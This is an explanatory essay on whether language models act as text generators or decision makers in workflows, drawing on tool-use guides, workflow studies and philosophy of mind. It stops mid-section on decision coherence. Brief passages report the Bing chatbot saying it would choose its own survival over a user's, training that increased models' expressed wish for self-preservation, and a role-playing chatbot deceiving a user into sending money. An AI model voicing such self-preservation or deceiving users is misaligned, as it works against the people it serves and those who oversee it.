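# Language models as text generators or decision makers: harmful text, delegated decisions and the care each role requires

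## What is the dispute, and how does generated text become a decision?

A language model is a computer system that developers train to predict the next piece of text. They usually train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known examples. When people use them to draft letters, summarise files or answer questions, somebody reads the output and decides whether to act on it. Companies and government offices also connect language models to other software, where the output can sort applicants, route a complaint or trigger a refund before anyone reads it.

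People disagree about how to describe what the model does in such a system. One camp holds that a language model only produces text. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) defend this view in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group. They object to saying that AI systems learn, think or decide. They argue that a model calculates which next word is statistically most plausible, with no message in mind and no intention behind the output. They regard the model as a product and hold that a company should answer for the harmful products it makes. In their view, saying that the model "decided" something draws attention away from the company. In its strongest form, the position is that only people and institutions make decisions, and that harmful output is bad text for which some person or firm is responsible.

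The other camp starts from the person affected by the output. If a housing application is rejected because a model's output was "reject", and nobody opened the file, this camp holds that the output decided the matter. It can be both text and a decision, as a court order is. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, takes neither side but provides the technical basis for this view. Once software carries out a model's outputs as actions and feeds the results back, the whole loop can work as a "decision-making controller", although the model is still predicting the next word at each step.

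A language model can fill two roles. It is a *text generator* when its output has an effect only through how a reader interprets it. It is a *decision maker* when its output determines what happens to someone, or which action software takes, unless somebody intervenes. The same model can fill both roles, so you can't tell from how it was built which one it is filling.

### How a language model produces text

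The term "language model" has two meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, note that people use it for the conversational assistant that also acts in the world, but that technically it means only a system that takes some words and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In their example, the model takes the fragment "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08.

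To turn the model's probabilities into text, a program has to pick a word, which it can do by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. A number below .44 yields "all", one from .44 up to .77 yields "the", and so on. If the draw yields "all", the program adds it to the fragment and runs the model again on the longer fragment. The model now gives "the" a probability of .77, "your" .17, "our" .04 and "of" .02. The program repeats these steps until the reply is complete. Engineers call the pieces tokens, since a piece may be a whole word or only part of one. Each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has generated so far.

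Whoever operates the model can change how the draw works. Lin explains that the program can always take the top candidate, or it can reshape the probabilities to make the output more predictable and less varied. With random draws, the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. This is harmless in a birthday poem but more awkward when two identical applications receive different labels, partly because of a setting the operator chose.

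The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions of tokens of text and have it predict each token from the ones before. After a miss, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, so that the right token becomes more probable next time. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages that follow. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on a collection of requests with suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same request, one chosen and one rejected, and trains the model towards the chosen one. In the textbook's example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The chosen response calls embezzling a felony and declines to help, while the rejected response begins with fake expense reports. The last stage trains the model on problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics or logic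 puzzles.

Lin argues that these later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter to a neutral predictor. So the claim that an assistant "only predicts likely words" is true only in the sense that the words are likely under a distribution that developers have deliberately shifted towards some answers and away from others. Lin accepts next-token prediction as an accurate description of the mechanism, but not as a complete account of the systems that people build with it.

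A language model can classify an application using the same calculation that continues a sentence. If a prompt ends with "This application is", a program can compare the probabilities of "complete" and "incomplete" as the next word and use the more probable one as the classification.

### Three senses of "decision"

In ordinary English, "decision" refers to several things that become separate once software is involved. The working distinction below has no legal standing.

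In the weakest sense, a decision is a *selection* of one option from several. Every label and every token is a selection in this sense. An *operative decision* is a selection that changes someone's situation unless a person intervenes. An *authorised decision* is an operative decision made by someone who has the legal power to make it and is legally answerable for it. A mail filter makes a selection when it marks a message as junk for the user to check. It makes an operative decision when it deletes a job offer before the user has read it. A benefits officer who signs a refusal makes an authorised decision. These distinctions don't depend on what, if anything, goes on inside the filter or the model.

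Many disputes about whether models decide arise because people switch between these senses of "decide". OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, says that a model "may decide that it needs data or functionality" from an outside program. It later says that the developer's own code takes "actions suggested by the model". Here "decide" means select, and "suggested" leaves the action itself to the developer, so people on either side of the dispute can quote the guide in their support.

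An older slogan relies on the authorised sense. A page reportedly from a 1979 internal IBM training course says that because nobody can hold a computer accountable, "a computer must never make a management decision". Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, collects the little that is known about the page's origin. A photograph appeared on Twitter in 2017, the owner reports that a flood destroyed the original in 2019, and IBM's archivist could not find a copy. The page is therefore weak evidence of IBM policy. Anyone who quotes the slogan to show that computers *cannot* decide has misread it, because there would be no reason to forbid computers from making the operative decision if they were unable to make it. The objection is that nobody could then hold the computer accountable.

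The same sorting helps clarify what the two camps claim. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji deny that a model has intentions and that it can carry responsibility. Their argument still allows that a model's output picks an option, and that this option can take effect without anyone reading it. The decision-maker camp is talking about operative decisions, so evidence that people do step in would count against its view, but the model's lack of intentions would not.

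The questions still worth arguing about are whether output that regularly takes effect without anyone reading it should carry the duties we attach to decisions, such as giving reasons and hearing the other side, and who should bear those duties.

### From output to effect

How a language model's output affects somebody's life depends on the *workflow*, meaning the software and office routine around the model. A hypothetical benefits office that runs housing support applications through a language model could use the output in at least five ways, each leaving a smaller role for a human reader than the one before.

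The office might ask the model for free text, such as a summary of each file for a caseworker to read. The output has an effect only through the caseworker, so the model is a text generator. It can still produce harmful text, which is text that injures or misleads when somebody reads it. A summary that leaves out a disability misleads the caseworker, and a draft letter that wrongly tells an applicant there is no right of appeal may, if sent, cause that applicant to miss the chance to appeal.

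Next, the office might ask the model for a one-word label, "grant" or "refuse". Ordinary software then finds the word in the output and moves the file to the matching queue. A caseworker reading a summary can question it, but the software sorts the file without any such check. The person who writes the prompt also narrows the outcome before any application arrives, because the model will rarely produce a third choice, such as "ask for more documents", if the prompt doesn't offer one.

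The model may instead output a score, such as a number from 0 to 100 for how doubtful an application looks, and the software might refuse every application above 70. If someone lowers the threshold to 60, more people may be refused even though the model and its scores haven't changed. Whoever lowered the threshold helped decide those extra cases, so it would be odd to say that the model alone decided them.

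Then there is the *tool call*: model output in a fixed format that software executes as an action, such as sending a message or changing a record. OpenAI sets out the sequence in five steps:

1. The developer's application sends the model a request, together with a list of the tools available.
2. The model returns a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its details.
3. The application's code carries out the call.
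4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model returns a final reply, or further tool calls.

The guide's example tools range from one that looks up the weather to one that issues refunds for lost orders. In the benefits office, the tool might close a case, and the detail to fill in would be the case number.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* contains the best evidence for each camp. The model "never runs anything on its own"; it emits a structured request, and separate code performs the operation. Yet the model determines when and how to call a tool. The guide describes the result as behaving "less like a text generator and more like a function you call", and it advises developers who are writing code to extract a decision from the model's prose to turn that decision into a tool call. By default, the model's output determines whether any call happens, but OpenAI lets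 developers prohibit tool calls, require at least one, or force a particular tool, in which case the model supplies only the details.

The last arrangement is a loop. The result of a tool call is added to the text that the model receives and changes the probabilities of what comes next. Software developers call a model that works towards a goal this way an *agent*. According to Anthropic, the developer's program keeps executing tools and returning results as long as the model's responses contain tool calls. For some tools, such as web search, the loop runs on Anthropic's servers and may go through several rounds before the customer's application receives anything. Our invented office could have an agent that handles a case without a caseworker reading any of the text between steps. It could query an income register, ask the applicant for a missing payslip, find on a later run that the deadline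 has passed, and close the case, with each selection depending on the one before it.

Lin gives an example of how much the surrounding software can matter. GeneGPT, a system that gave a language model access to public genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a benchmark of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This result is about competence rather than authority, but it undercuts the idea that one can tell what a system will do from the fact that its central part predicts words.

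### One model in four offices

Suppose the invented benefits office handles 10,000 applications a year and its model wrongly suggests refusing 300 of them. How these errors affect applicants depends on the workflow.

| What the office does with the suggestions | Wrongful refusals that result |
|---|---|
| Staff never use them | 0 |
| Careful reviewers catch 80% of the errors | 60 |
| Hurried reviewers catch 20% of the errors | 240 |
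| Refusals issue automatically | 300 |

The model, its output and its 3% rate of wrongly suggested refusals are the same in every row. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, 300 × (1 − *c*) wrongful refusals remain. The zero in the top row counts only refusals caused by the model's suggestions, since officers working alone also make mistakes. The table leaves out the opposite error of granting support to people who do not qualify.

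Where staff ignore the suggestions, the model makes 10,000 selections and no operative decision. Where refusals issue automatically, its selections are operative. The two offices with reviewers are harder to place. An officer signs each refusal, so on paper every decision is an authorised human one, yet in the hurried office four out of five wrong suggestions go through anyway. (Whether real reviewers are more like the careful ones or the hurried ones is a matter for evidence.)

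The hurried office in the example could cut its wrongful refusals from 240 to 60 by giving reviewers enough time to check carefully. If reviewers still caught only a fifth of the errors, the office would need a model that makes 75 such errors instead of 300 to get the same result.

Two medical trials reported by Lin show that the workflow can determine whether a model's advice helps. In a randomised trial from 2024, physicians with access to the model GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. A follow-up trial kept the same test cases and scoring, but the clinician and the AI each made an independent assessment, and the AI then produced a synthesis of the two. Clinicians working this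 way reached 82–85% accuracy, against 75% with conventional resources. Lin attributes the improvement to the workflow, because the model had not changed. Both trials used written test cases rather than patients, so they measured diagnostic reasoning under good conditions.

### What people build

Nobody has a complete count of how often people use language models as text generators or as decision makers, but two studies from 2026 give partial counts.

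Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 publicly available workflows for n8n, a platform on which users connect applications by linking boxes on a screen. They used another language model to sort the workflows by the main task of the language model in each. When they checked 200 workflows by hand, they agreed with the sorting on 192. Text generation was the most common task (31.12%), followed by extracting information from documents (18.34%), planning or carrying out multi-step tasks (16.64%) and classification (9.68%).

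However, a model's task does not show which role it has. One workflow in the study collects new Gmail messages every 15 minutes, has a model classify them and generate a reply to each, and saves the replies as drafts that a person must then send. If the final step were "send" instead of "save draft", the same text would go out under the owner's name without anyone having seen it. For this reason, Tang and colleagues also traced where the output could go. In 41.80% of workflows, it could reach an outside service after passing through intermediate logic, such as a condition or a format check. In 26.52%, it could reach one directly. Only 2.78% had an explicit human approval step on the way. They found no path from the model to an outside action in another 22.71%, and could not classify 6.20%.

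The two largest figures add up to 68% of workflows, but models do not necessarily make operative decisions in all of them. An "outside action" in this study may be a message to a colleague or a new row in a database, and either may only put text in front of a reader. The figure for human approval could be too high, because the researchers counted a workflow as human-gated if even one path ran through an approval step, or too low, because they could not see approval that happens outside the software. Public templates also lean towards demonstrations and tutorials, and they show how a workflow was designed, not what happened when somebody ran it. Still, the study establishes that designers on this platform commonly connect model output to action and seldom build a human checkpoint in between.

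One of its case studies is hard to classify as either clerical work or deciding. A workflow for tracking invoices uses a Claude model only to extract the supplier, the amounts and similar details from scanned text. Ordinary code then tidies the result, looks for duplicates, compares the invoice with existing records and passes it to a switch named "Decide Fate", which routes it. Ambiguous cases go to a person, who marks the invoice as paid or unpaid or archives it. The model never chooses a route, but the details it extracts largely determine which one the invoice takes. The checks can catch a garbled or duplicate entry but may miss a wrong amount that looks plausible, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Extraction may therefore belong with classification among the tasks in which a model's output determines a decision.

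The other count comes from *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (Gomes, Selb and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 software-engineering studies in which language models did part of the research. The review identified 69 separate tasks. The models did 42 of them with little or no human involvement. In 13 they assisted an actively involved researcher, and in another 13 they assessed material, for instance by scoring the quality of code comments. Only one task was decision support, where the model advises and a person makes the final judgement. Gomes and colleagues remark that in classification and screening the model "produces decisions rather than supporting human judgment". A typical example is reading titles and abstracts to determine which papers enter a literature review.

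The decisions here are mostly selections, such as which papers to include in a literature review. Leaving a paper out has little effect on its author, and a single research field is a poor guide to what hospitals or tax offices do. Still, these researchers were trained in method and had their work peer-reviewed, and they gave the model the whole task far more often than they asked it for advice.

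*To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. They were comfortable with a language model as a tool under clear human control. "If it's suggesting things and I'm still deciding, that feels fine," one software engineer said. They grew uneasy when a model was expected to contribute its own judgements and no one could tell who would be responsible for the outcome. Some teams narrowed the model's task or added review steps, and some dropped a capable system. Another engineer recalled that the breakthrough on one project was "making the role clearer" rather than getting a better model.

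The difference may come from who was asked. Large companies have governance procedures and reputations to protect, while anyone can post an n8n template. Developers may also describe the arrangement they would be willing to defend, and people may skip the work of building and staffing an approval step when nobody requires it.

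## What is the case for treating a language model as only a text generator?

### The argument from training

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gives the classic version of the best-known argument, which starts from how developers train a model. People mean something by their words and fit them to what they think the listener knows. A model's training data contains only the words and never included sharing a thought with a listener, so the paper concludes that there is no communicative intent behind the output. The model joins word sequences according to how such sequences tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". The paper calls it a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning that chance plays a part. The output seems coherent because readers treat it like any other text, imagining an author and working out what that author meant.

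The 2021 paper deals mainly with generated text, but it also warns of "allocational" harms, which affect what people receive, when a biased model becomes part of a system that classifies text. It doesn't go as far as the many people who say that a system which means nothing by "reject" can't have rejected anybody. Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots*, a set of replies to common misreadings, recalls that when she and her co-authors wrote the paper in 2020, people mostly weren't using language models to produce text. She also objects when people say she called a model "just" a stochastic parrot, since "just" implies a ranking.

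She hasn't softened her view of what the models do, and now also calls them synthetic text extruding machines. Yet Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter she writes with Alex Hanna and others, introduced a June 2026 article on emergency calls in Seattle with the question "Will the LLM decide you need an ambulance?" Readers can understand that question without a theory of machine intention, because what matters to the caller is whether an ambulance will come.

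A language model's output can settle a decision even if the model has no communicative intent, just as a coin toss settles which team kicks off because the referee acts on the result. Lin similarly argues that the concerns behind the "stochastic parrot" label, such as where the data came from and whether the words refer to anything, don't imply that the pretraining objective limits what a deployed system can do. Lin therefore recommends describing the whole deployed system, including its tools and its method of picking tokens.

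Philosophers have made the reply more general. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls it a "Redescription Fallacy" to conclude that a model can't capture some human mental capacity because its operations are merely statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. The paper argues that such questions depend at least partly on evidence about what happens inside the model. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues instead from what users want, which is a joke or some advice rather than just any next token. This reply is weaker because users can be wrong about what they are dealing with.

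The training argument also has a stronger, empirical version. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) used the task a model is trained on to predict what mistakes it would make. The paper found weaknesses this way, but also called it remarkable that a next-word predictor could handle rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Its results come from the models of 2023 and are weak evidence of current error rates. The method can still help an office predict which applications its model is likely to get wrong, but an office would ask that only if the output affected the applicants.

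### The argument from role-play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that when a chatbot writes "I will cancel your order", "I" refers to a character. In the simplest kind of chatbot, a program alternates the model's text with the user's and starts with a hidden script that introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model then continues the conversation as its training text suggests such a character would.

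The character a model plays can change during a conversation. Fiction has many rejected lovers and many computers that turn on people to protect themselves, so the model may reply like one of them if the conversation drifts that way. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that, if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own". Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot was producing the sort of thing that threatened characters say in the training text, rather than expressing a survival instinct.

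They support the argument with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot, they argue, never settles on one and only generates answers that fit its earlier answers. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

The same could happen in the invented benefits office. A model might write "I have decided to refuse this application because proof of income is missing" when no verdict existed before it generated those words. Regenerating the reply might produce a different reason, or an approval. Shanahan and colleagues note that the problem is easy to avoid in the game by having the model record its object in a hidden monologue. Many current models generate reasoning before they reply, so a verdict may exist before the applicant's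 letter does. Even then, this reasoning is also generated text, and the office would have to check that the final answer follows it.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot acts but doesn't act "for itself". They also give the best reply to their own argument. If a chatbot can use email or reach a bank account, "its role-played actions can have real consequences", and a user it has deceived into sending money will take little comfort from learning that it was playing a part. Similarly, a cheque that an actor signs on stage would move real money if someone had connected the prop chequebook to a real account, whatever the character intended.

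There is also some doubt about which models the argument covers. The paper is about base models, which are trained only to predict text. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well the metaphor applies after further training, when the line between the model and its characters may start to break down. Companies usually give their chatbots this further training, so the argument is least certain for the models an office is likely to use. Shanahan and colleagues still prefer the metaphor to taking a model's words literally. They cite an experiment in which some forms of training on human feedback made models *more* inclined to express a wish for self-preservation.

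### The argument from personal stake

Acting for oneself seems to matter most in grave decisions. DeVita's *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* separates everyday choices, such as what to eat, from life-altering ones, such as whom to marry or how to treat a patient. DeVita argues that grave choices involve risk, morality, and a person's relationship to themselves and to others. This suggests an argument that a decision in the full sense requires a personal stake. A surgeon who chooses badly has to live with the result, but a language model has nothing to lose whichever word comes next, so it may produce a verdict without making a decision in that sense.

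DeVita puts more weight on moral knowledge than on risk. People learn how to treat others by living among them, and DeVita doubts that a machine could learn this from records of what people chose. DeVita gives the example of an emergency room after a motorway pile-up, with more victims than the staff can treat. The physicians go back and forth between medical facts and moral claims while the scene keeps changing, and DeVita thinks this mixture is "too complex to compute".

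The philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg are more hopeful. DeVita reports their proposal that developers give a system ethical rules and survey data on which features people consider relevant to a choice, such as who receives a donated kidney, and remove the features that reflect bias. DeVita objects that people would still disagree about how to weigh a patient's health against time on the waiting list, and that the judgements in a survey may be wrong. Both objections are sound, but a hospital committee also has to choose weights, and its members may also be wrong. DeVita doesn't test the claim about computation, which is a prediction about competence. The diagnostic trials that Lin reports bear only on the factual half of that claim.

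The idea that a decision maker needs a personal stake fits judges poorly. Courts disqualify a judge who stands to gain or lose from a case, and an applicant should hope that the benefits officer has no interest in refusing. We do want officials to have their job, reputation and conscience at stake, but the first two depend on somebody being able to hold them accountable, so much of the argument is about accountability. The argument gives a good reason not to hand grave decisions to a model, and DeVita recommends caution in such projects without asking anyone to drop them. But an office may hand the decision over anyway, and a patient or applicant, unlike the model, then has to live with the result.

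### The argument from cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think comparing a model with a person is the wrong place to start. Intelligent agents, in their account, perceive and act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and form new goals. A large model instead lets people use information that other people have accumulated, as writing, print and internet search do. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's replies. In their view, we imagine an agent behind the screen because large collective systems are hard to think about, and people have always used characters in stories to help them do so.

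The comparison with a library supports the text-generator view, because a library catalogue helps people find information but doesn't decide things like housing applications. But Farrell and colleagues also compare models with markets and bureaucracies, which affect people even when nobody consults them for information. A price or an official category reduces many details to something simple enough to act on, and some people lose out because of the details it omits.

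Two of the four, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, develop this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026. They retell the historian William Cronon's account of grain grading in nineteenth-century Chicago, where the grades helped determine what farmers earned even though they had no intentions. Buyers wanted broad grades so they could trade grain without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators, who bought from the farmers, could then mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how a scheme that looked so technical was cheating them.

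Software agents have weakened this argument somewhat. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that AI systems were still "very far" from having the abilities of an intelligent agent, though they allowed that future systems might have them. The agents of 2026 already meet part of the group's definition, in that they act, read the result and use it to choose the next step. Whoever runs them usually sets their goals, so they still differ from people in that respect.

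In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi deny that large models are becoming self-motivated agents, but they accept that AI could perhaps automate some bureaucratic processes completely. They worry more about unusual cases. An official who meets a case that nobody foresaw can use it to refine their understanding of the policy. A "street-level algorithm", a term from the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, applies the boundary it learned in training, perhaps with misplaced confidence. Farrell and Shalizi expect the same of language models, because developers train them to do well on average and rare cases have little effect on the average. Their account therefore implies that a social technology can apply a policy to a person without having intentions.

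At least one critic who used the parrot image no longer uses it for agents. Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* describes "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agentic systems and uses "stochastic flocks" instead. Tech Policy Press' *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of Useful AI* gives a practical reason for the change. An agentic system produces convincing code as well as persuasive text, and people find that code harder to interrupt, trace or audit than a single output. Errors can pile up unseen until something breaks. The essay does not claim that the agents understand anything, and describes the code as written "without thinking". The parrot image no longer fits because the harm may come from what the code does, even if nobody reads it.

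The comparison with cultural technology exposes one limit on what a model can do. Some judges and legal scholars have suggested consulting models about the ordinary meaning of legal terms, since models have absorbed so much everyday language. Pruss and Allen (2025) reply in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that applying a legal term always involves a judgement about what ought to count, and that crowdsourcing the meaning of a law lacks democratic legitimacy. If a law bans vehicles from a park, even a perfect summary of how people use the word "vehicle" would not give anyone the authority to fine a child for skateboarding there.

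### The argument from responsibility

Some people hold the text-generator view mainly because they share Williams and Tobin-Miyaji's worry about companies escaping blame. People who hear "the system decided" may look for the fault in the system, which can't pay compensation or lose its job, and the people who installed it will escape blame.

Bender has made a related point about language for years. In an interview about the parrot metaphor, Bender, Costello and colleagues discuss how careless metaphors and talk of machines as if they were people can hide harms. Bender's encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the problem to the field's name, which she calls a marketing term from its first use. The organisers of a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth needed a label that would cover their varied interests and appeal to a funder.

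But the word "tool" can also shield people from blame. Suppose the invented benefits office wrongly refuses a family. The office says the model made the decision. The vendor says it only sold a writing tool, and that the office made the decision by connecting the tool to its case system. Each answer may sound reasonable on its own, but together they leave the family with nobody to complain to. People usually blame the user of a tool for what it does, which suits a vendor that shaped the model's answers in training and knew how customers would connect it. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji avoid this problem by calling the model a *product*, because firms can be liable for harmful products. Their conclusion rests on manufacturers' duties, so it would hold even if the product made decisions.

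I think the responsibility argument is right about the danger but wrong about the remedy. A description can be true even if it has bad effects. An office could say that its model's output settled 300 cases last year and that its director is responsible for every one. Bender, Gebru and colleagues suggest something similar in a footnote to their 2021 paper. They propose distinguishing real communication from text that software has merely steered towards a topic or style by asking whether the system, "or the organization deploying the system", is accountable for the truth of what it produces. An organisation can accept that accountability whether people call the model a text generator or a decision maker.

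### The argument from the reader

The last argument, which is much older than computers, is that words can cause harm only if somebody reads them and then believes, repeats or acts on them. The argument holds that this person should answer for the result because they could have done otherwise. It works well for a letter that a model drafts and a person edits, signs and sends.

The case for treating a language model as only a text generator is weaker where the reader has little real choice. Bender, Gebru and colleagues point out that abusive or stereotyped text can hurt the people it describes as soon as they read it, before anyone chooses to act. They also warn that fluent output raises the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

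Even John Stuart Mill, one of the great defenders of free expression, thought this defence had limits. He argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the press should be free to circulate the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor. But he thought someone might deserve punishment for voicing it to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house, or for handing it round the mob on a placard, because in those circumstances the words would be "a positive instigation to some mischievous act".

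The opinion is the same in the newspaper and on the placard. Mill doesn't explain why the setting matters so much, but a natural explanation is that a newspaper reader has time to doubt the claim, or to hear the corn-dealer's side, before acting, while the mob at the door has almost no time.

Workflows differ in a similar way. A summary that a caseworker reads with the file open is like the newspaper in Mill's example. The word "refuse", shown to a reviewer with two hundred files to clear by evening, is closer to the placard. When software carries out "refuse" directly, the argument that a reader decides whether to act on the text no longer applies. The software will issue the refusal unless someone has programmed it not to, while anyone in Mill's mob could still have gone home.

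Mill was writing about people who hold opinions, so we can't use his passage to decide whether a model's output deserves protection as speech (free-speech defences in court are a separate matter). His test also depends on instigation, and a label such as "incomplete" doesn't incite anyone. Another sentence from the same paragraph is more useful for tool calls: "No one pretends that actions should be as free as opinions."

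### Which decisions the arguments rule out

None of these arguments refutes the claim that a model makes selections. The training argument depends on that claim, since it describes a model that picks one token after another.

Most of these arguments count against a model making an *authorised decision*, which requires legal power and answerability. The training argument implies that a model's words lack the intention we expect behind an official's. If the role-play argument is right, there is also no settled "I" to hold to those words later. The argument from personal stake is that a model can't suffer for a bad choice, which matters mainly because suffering is part of how we hold people to account. The cultural-technology argument refutes the idea that a model is an independent official with its own aims, and Pruss and Allen's objection shows why a summary of usage carries no legal authority.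 The responsibility argument gives a reason to refuse a model that authority even if a legislature could grant it, since the people behind the model might then escape responsibility.

*Operative decisions* are harder to rule out because an output counts as one if it will change someone's situation unless a person steps in. Coins and grain grades can meet this condition without having intentions. Only the reader argument directly addresses this sense of "decision". It holds when someone reads the output before the software acts on it and has enough time, information and authority to stop it.

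## What is the case for calling a language model a decision maker?

Someone who calls a language model a decision maker may mean that it behaves like one, that its choices are as consistent as a decision maker's should be, or that an institution treats its output as the decision. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true of a model even if the others are not.

### Predicting behaviour from beliefs and aims

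*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), a philosophical essay, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, you work out what the thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume it will work as designed. People can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want, given its position, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. A chess player takes this stance when she expects the computer not to take her knight because doing so would lose a rook.

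Dennett thinks this is more than a useful pretence. He holds that a system really does have beliefs if the strategy predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously", and that the only way to confirm this is to check how well the strategy works. Views of this kind are called interpretationism. On these views, the argument from training has little force, because what a system was trained to do doesn't determine which stance predicts its behaviour best.

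Several philosophers have applied the idea to language models. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that a model's use of a name to refer to something new is easier to explain by crediting the model with beliefs, desires and intentions than by describing its implementation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that every viable interpretationist theory implies that language agents have beliefs and desires.

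Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They ask whether models represent the world internally and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence of internal representation, some of it from a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence on action inconclusive, because it was unclear whether a model's outputs were stable enough to count as pursuing goals.

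The standard objection is that a thermostat also passes this test. Dennett agrees, and describes the thermostat as turning off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. His other examples include clams, apple trees and lightning. If all of these have beliefs and aims, saying that a language model has them too gives a benefits office little reason to treat the model differently from a thermostat.

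One answer relies on Dennett's word "voluminously", since there is very little about a thermostat to predict, and its wiring diagram predicts that just as well. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes this answer more precise with a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. Saying that the animal wants food explains what they have in common. One mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. The software agent in our invented benefits office does better on this test. If a payslip is missing, it might query an income register, write to the applicant or search older files, and these actions have in common that each could establish the applicant's income.

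Another answer is to add requirements. *AI Wellbeing* describes "supplemented" versions of interpretationism, on which being predictable in this way is enough for belief only if certain background conditions also hold. These versions exclude the thermostat, but they may exclude language models too, depending on the conditions. If a living body is required, for example, language models are excluded regardless of how they behave.

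*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people readily adopt the intentional stance towards anything that uses language or pursues a goal, and warns against treating this tendency as evidence of real intentions. The warning is fair, but it applies to observers' impressions, whereas Dennett's criterion is successful prediction, which researchers can measure.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well a single degree of belief could predict a model's replies, using nine models. Each case had an unknown with two possible answers: whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a certain player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher result. They asked the model 16 questions about each case. Some were about how probable an answer was, and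 others required a choice, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet. From the replies to some questions, they inferred a number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining replies.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of replies correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted their method on two of the subjects and tested it on the third. The same number worked across estimates, bets and medical choices, whereas the single number that predicts a thermostat's behaviour applies to only one question. The number worked much less well for weaker models, whose choices also changed with the wording. These models often acted only at a higher level of confidence if the question presented the action as a bet.

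One of their results makes it harder to say what has the belief. Two models reasoned about the same case five times and gave a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before, so a belief may be specific to one run of the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) likewise warns that a change of context easily alters a model's beliefs, and that models tend to treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. The belief may then belong to a character, as in the role-play argument.

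Smolin and Wilder tested only one-off questions with two possible answers, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. The argument here needs only the weaker conclusion that a capable model's selections can follow from an assessment of the case that stays fairly constant when the question changes, which makes them more than a series of unrelated word choices.

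### Choices that hang together

Decision theory sets a stricter standard, which requires choices to be consistent with one another. Preferences are *transitive* if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose the benefits office has one emergency flat and asks its model to compare three applicants two at a time. The model favours Ali over Ben, Ben over Cara, and Cara over Ali. If staff compare two applicants and then compare the winner with the third, the order determines who gets the flat. Cara gets it if they start with Ali and Ben, Ali gets it if they start with Ben and Cara, and Ben gets it if they start with Ali and Cara.

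Preferences are *complete* if, for every pair of options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. When preferences are complete and transitive, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual rule is to choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

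*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a student who may drop out of college. Offering unnecessary support costs 100, while failing to offer support to a student who then drops out costs 1,000. The rule is to choose the option with the lower expected cost.

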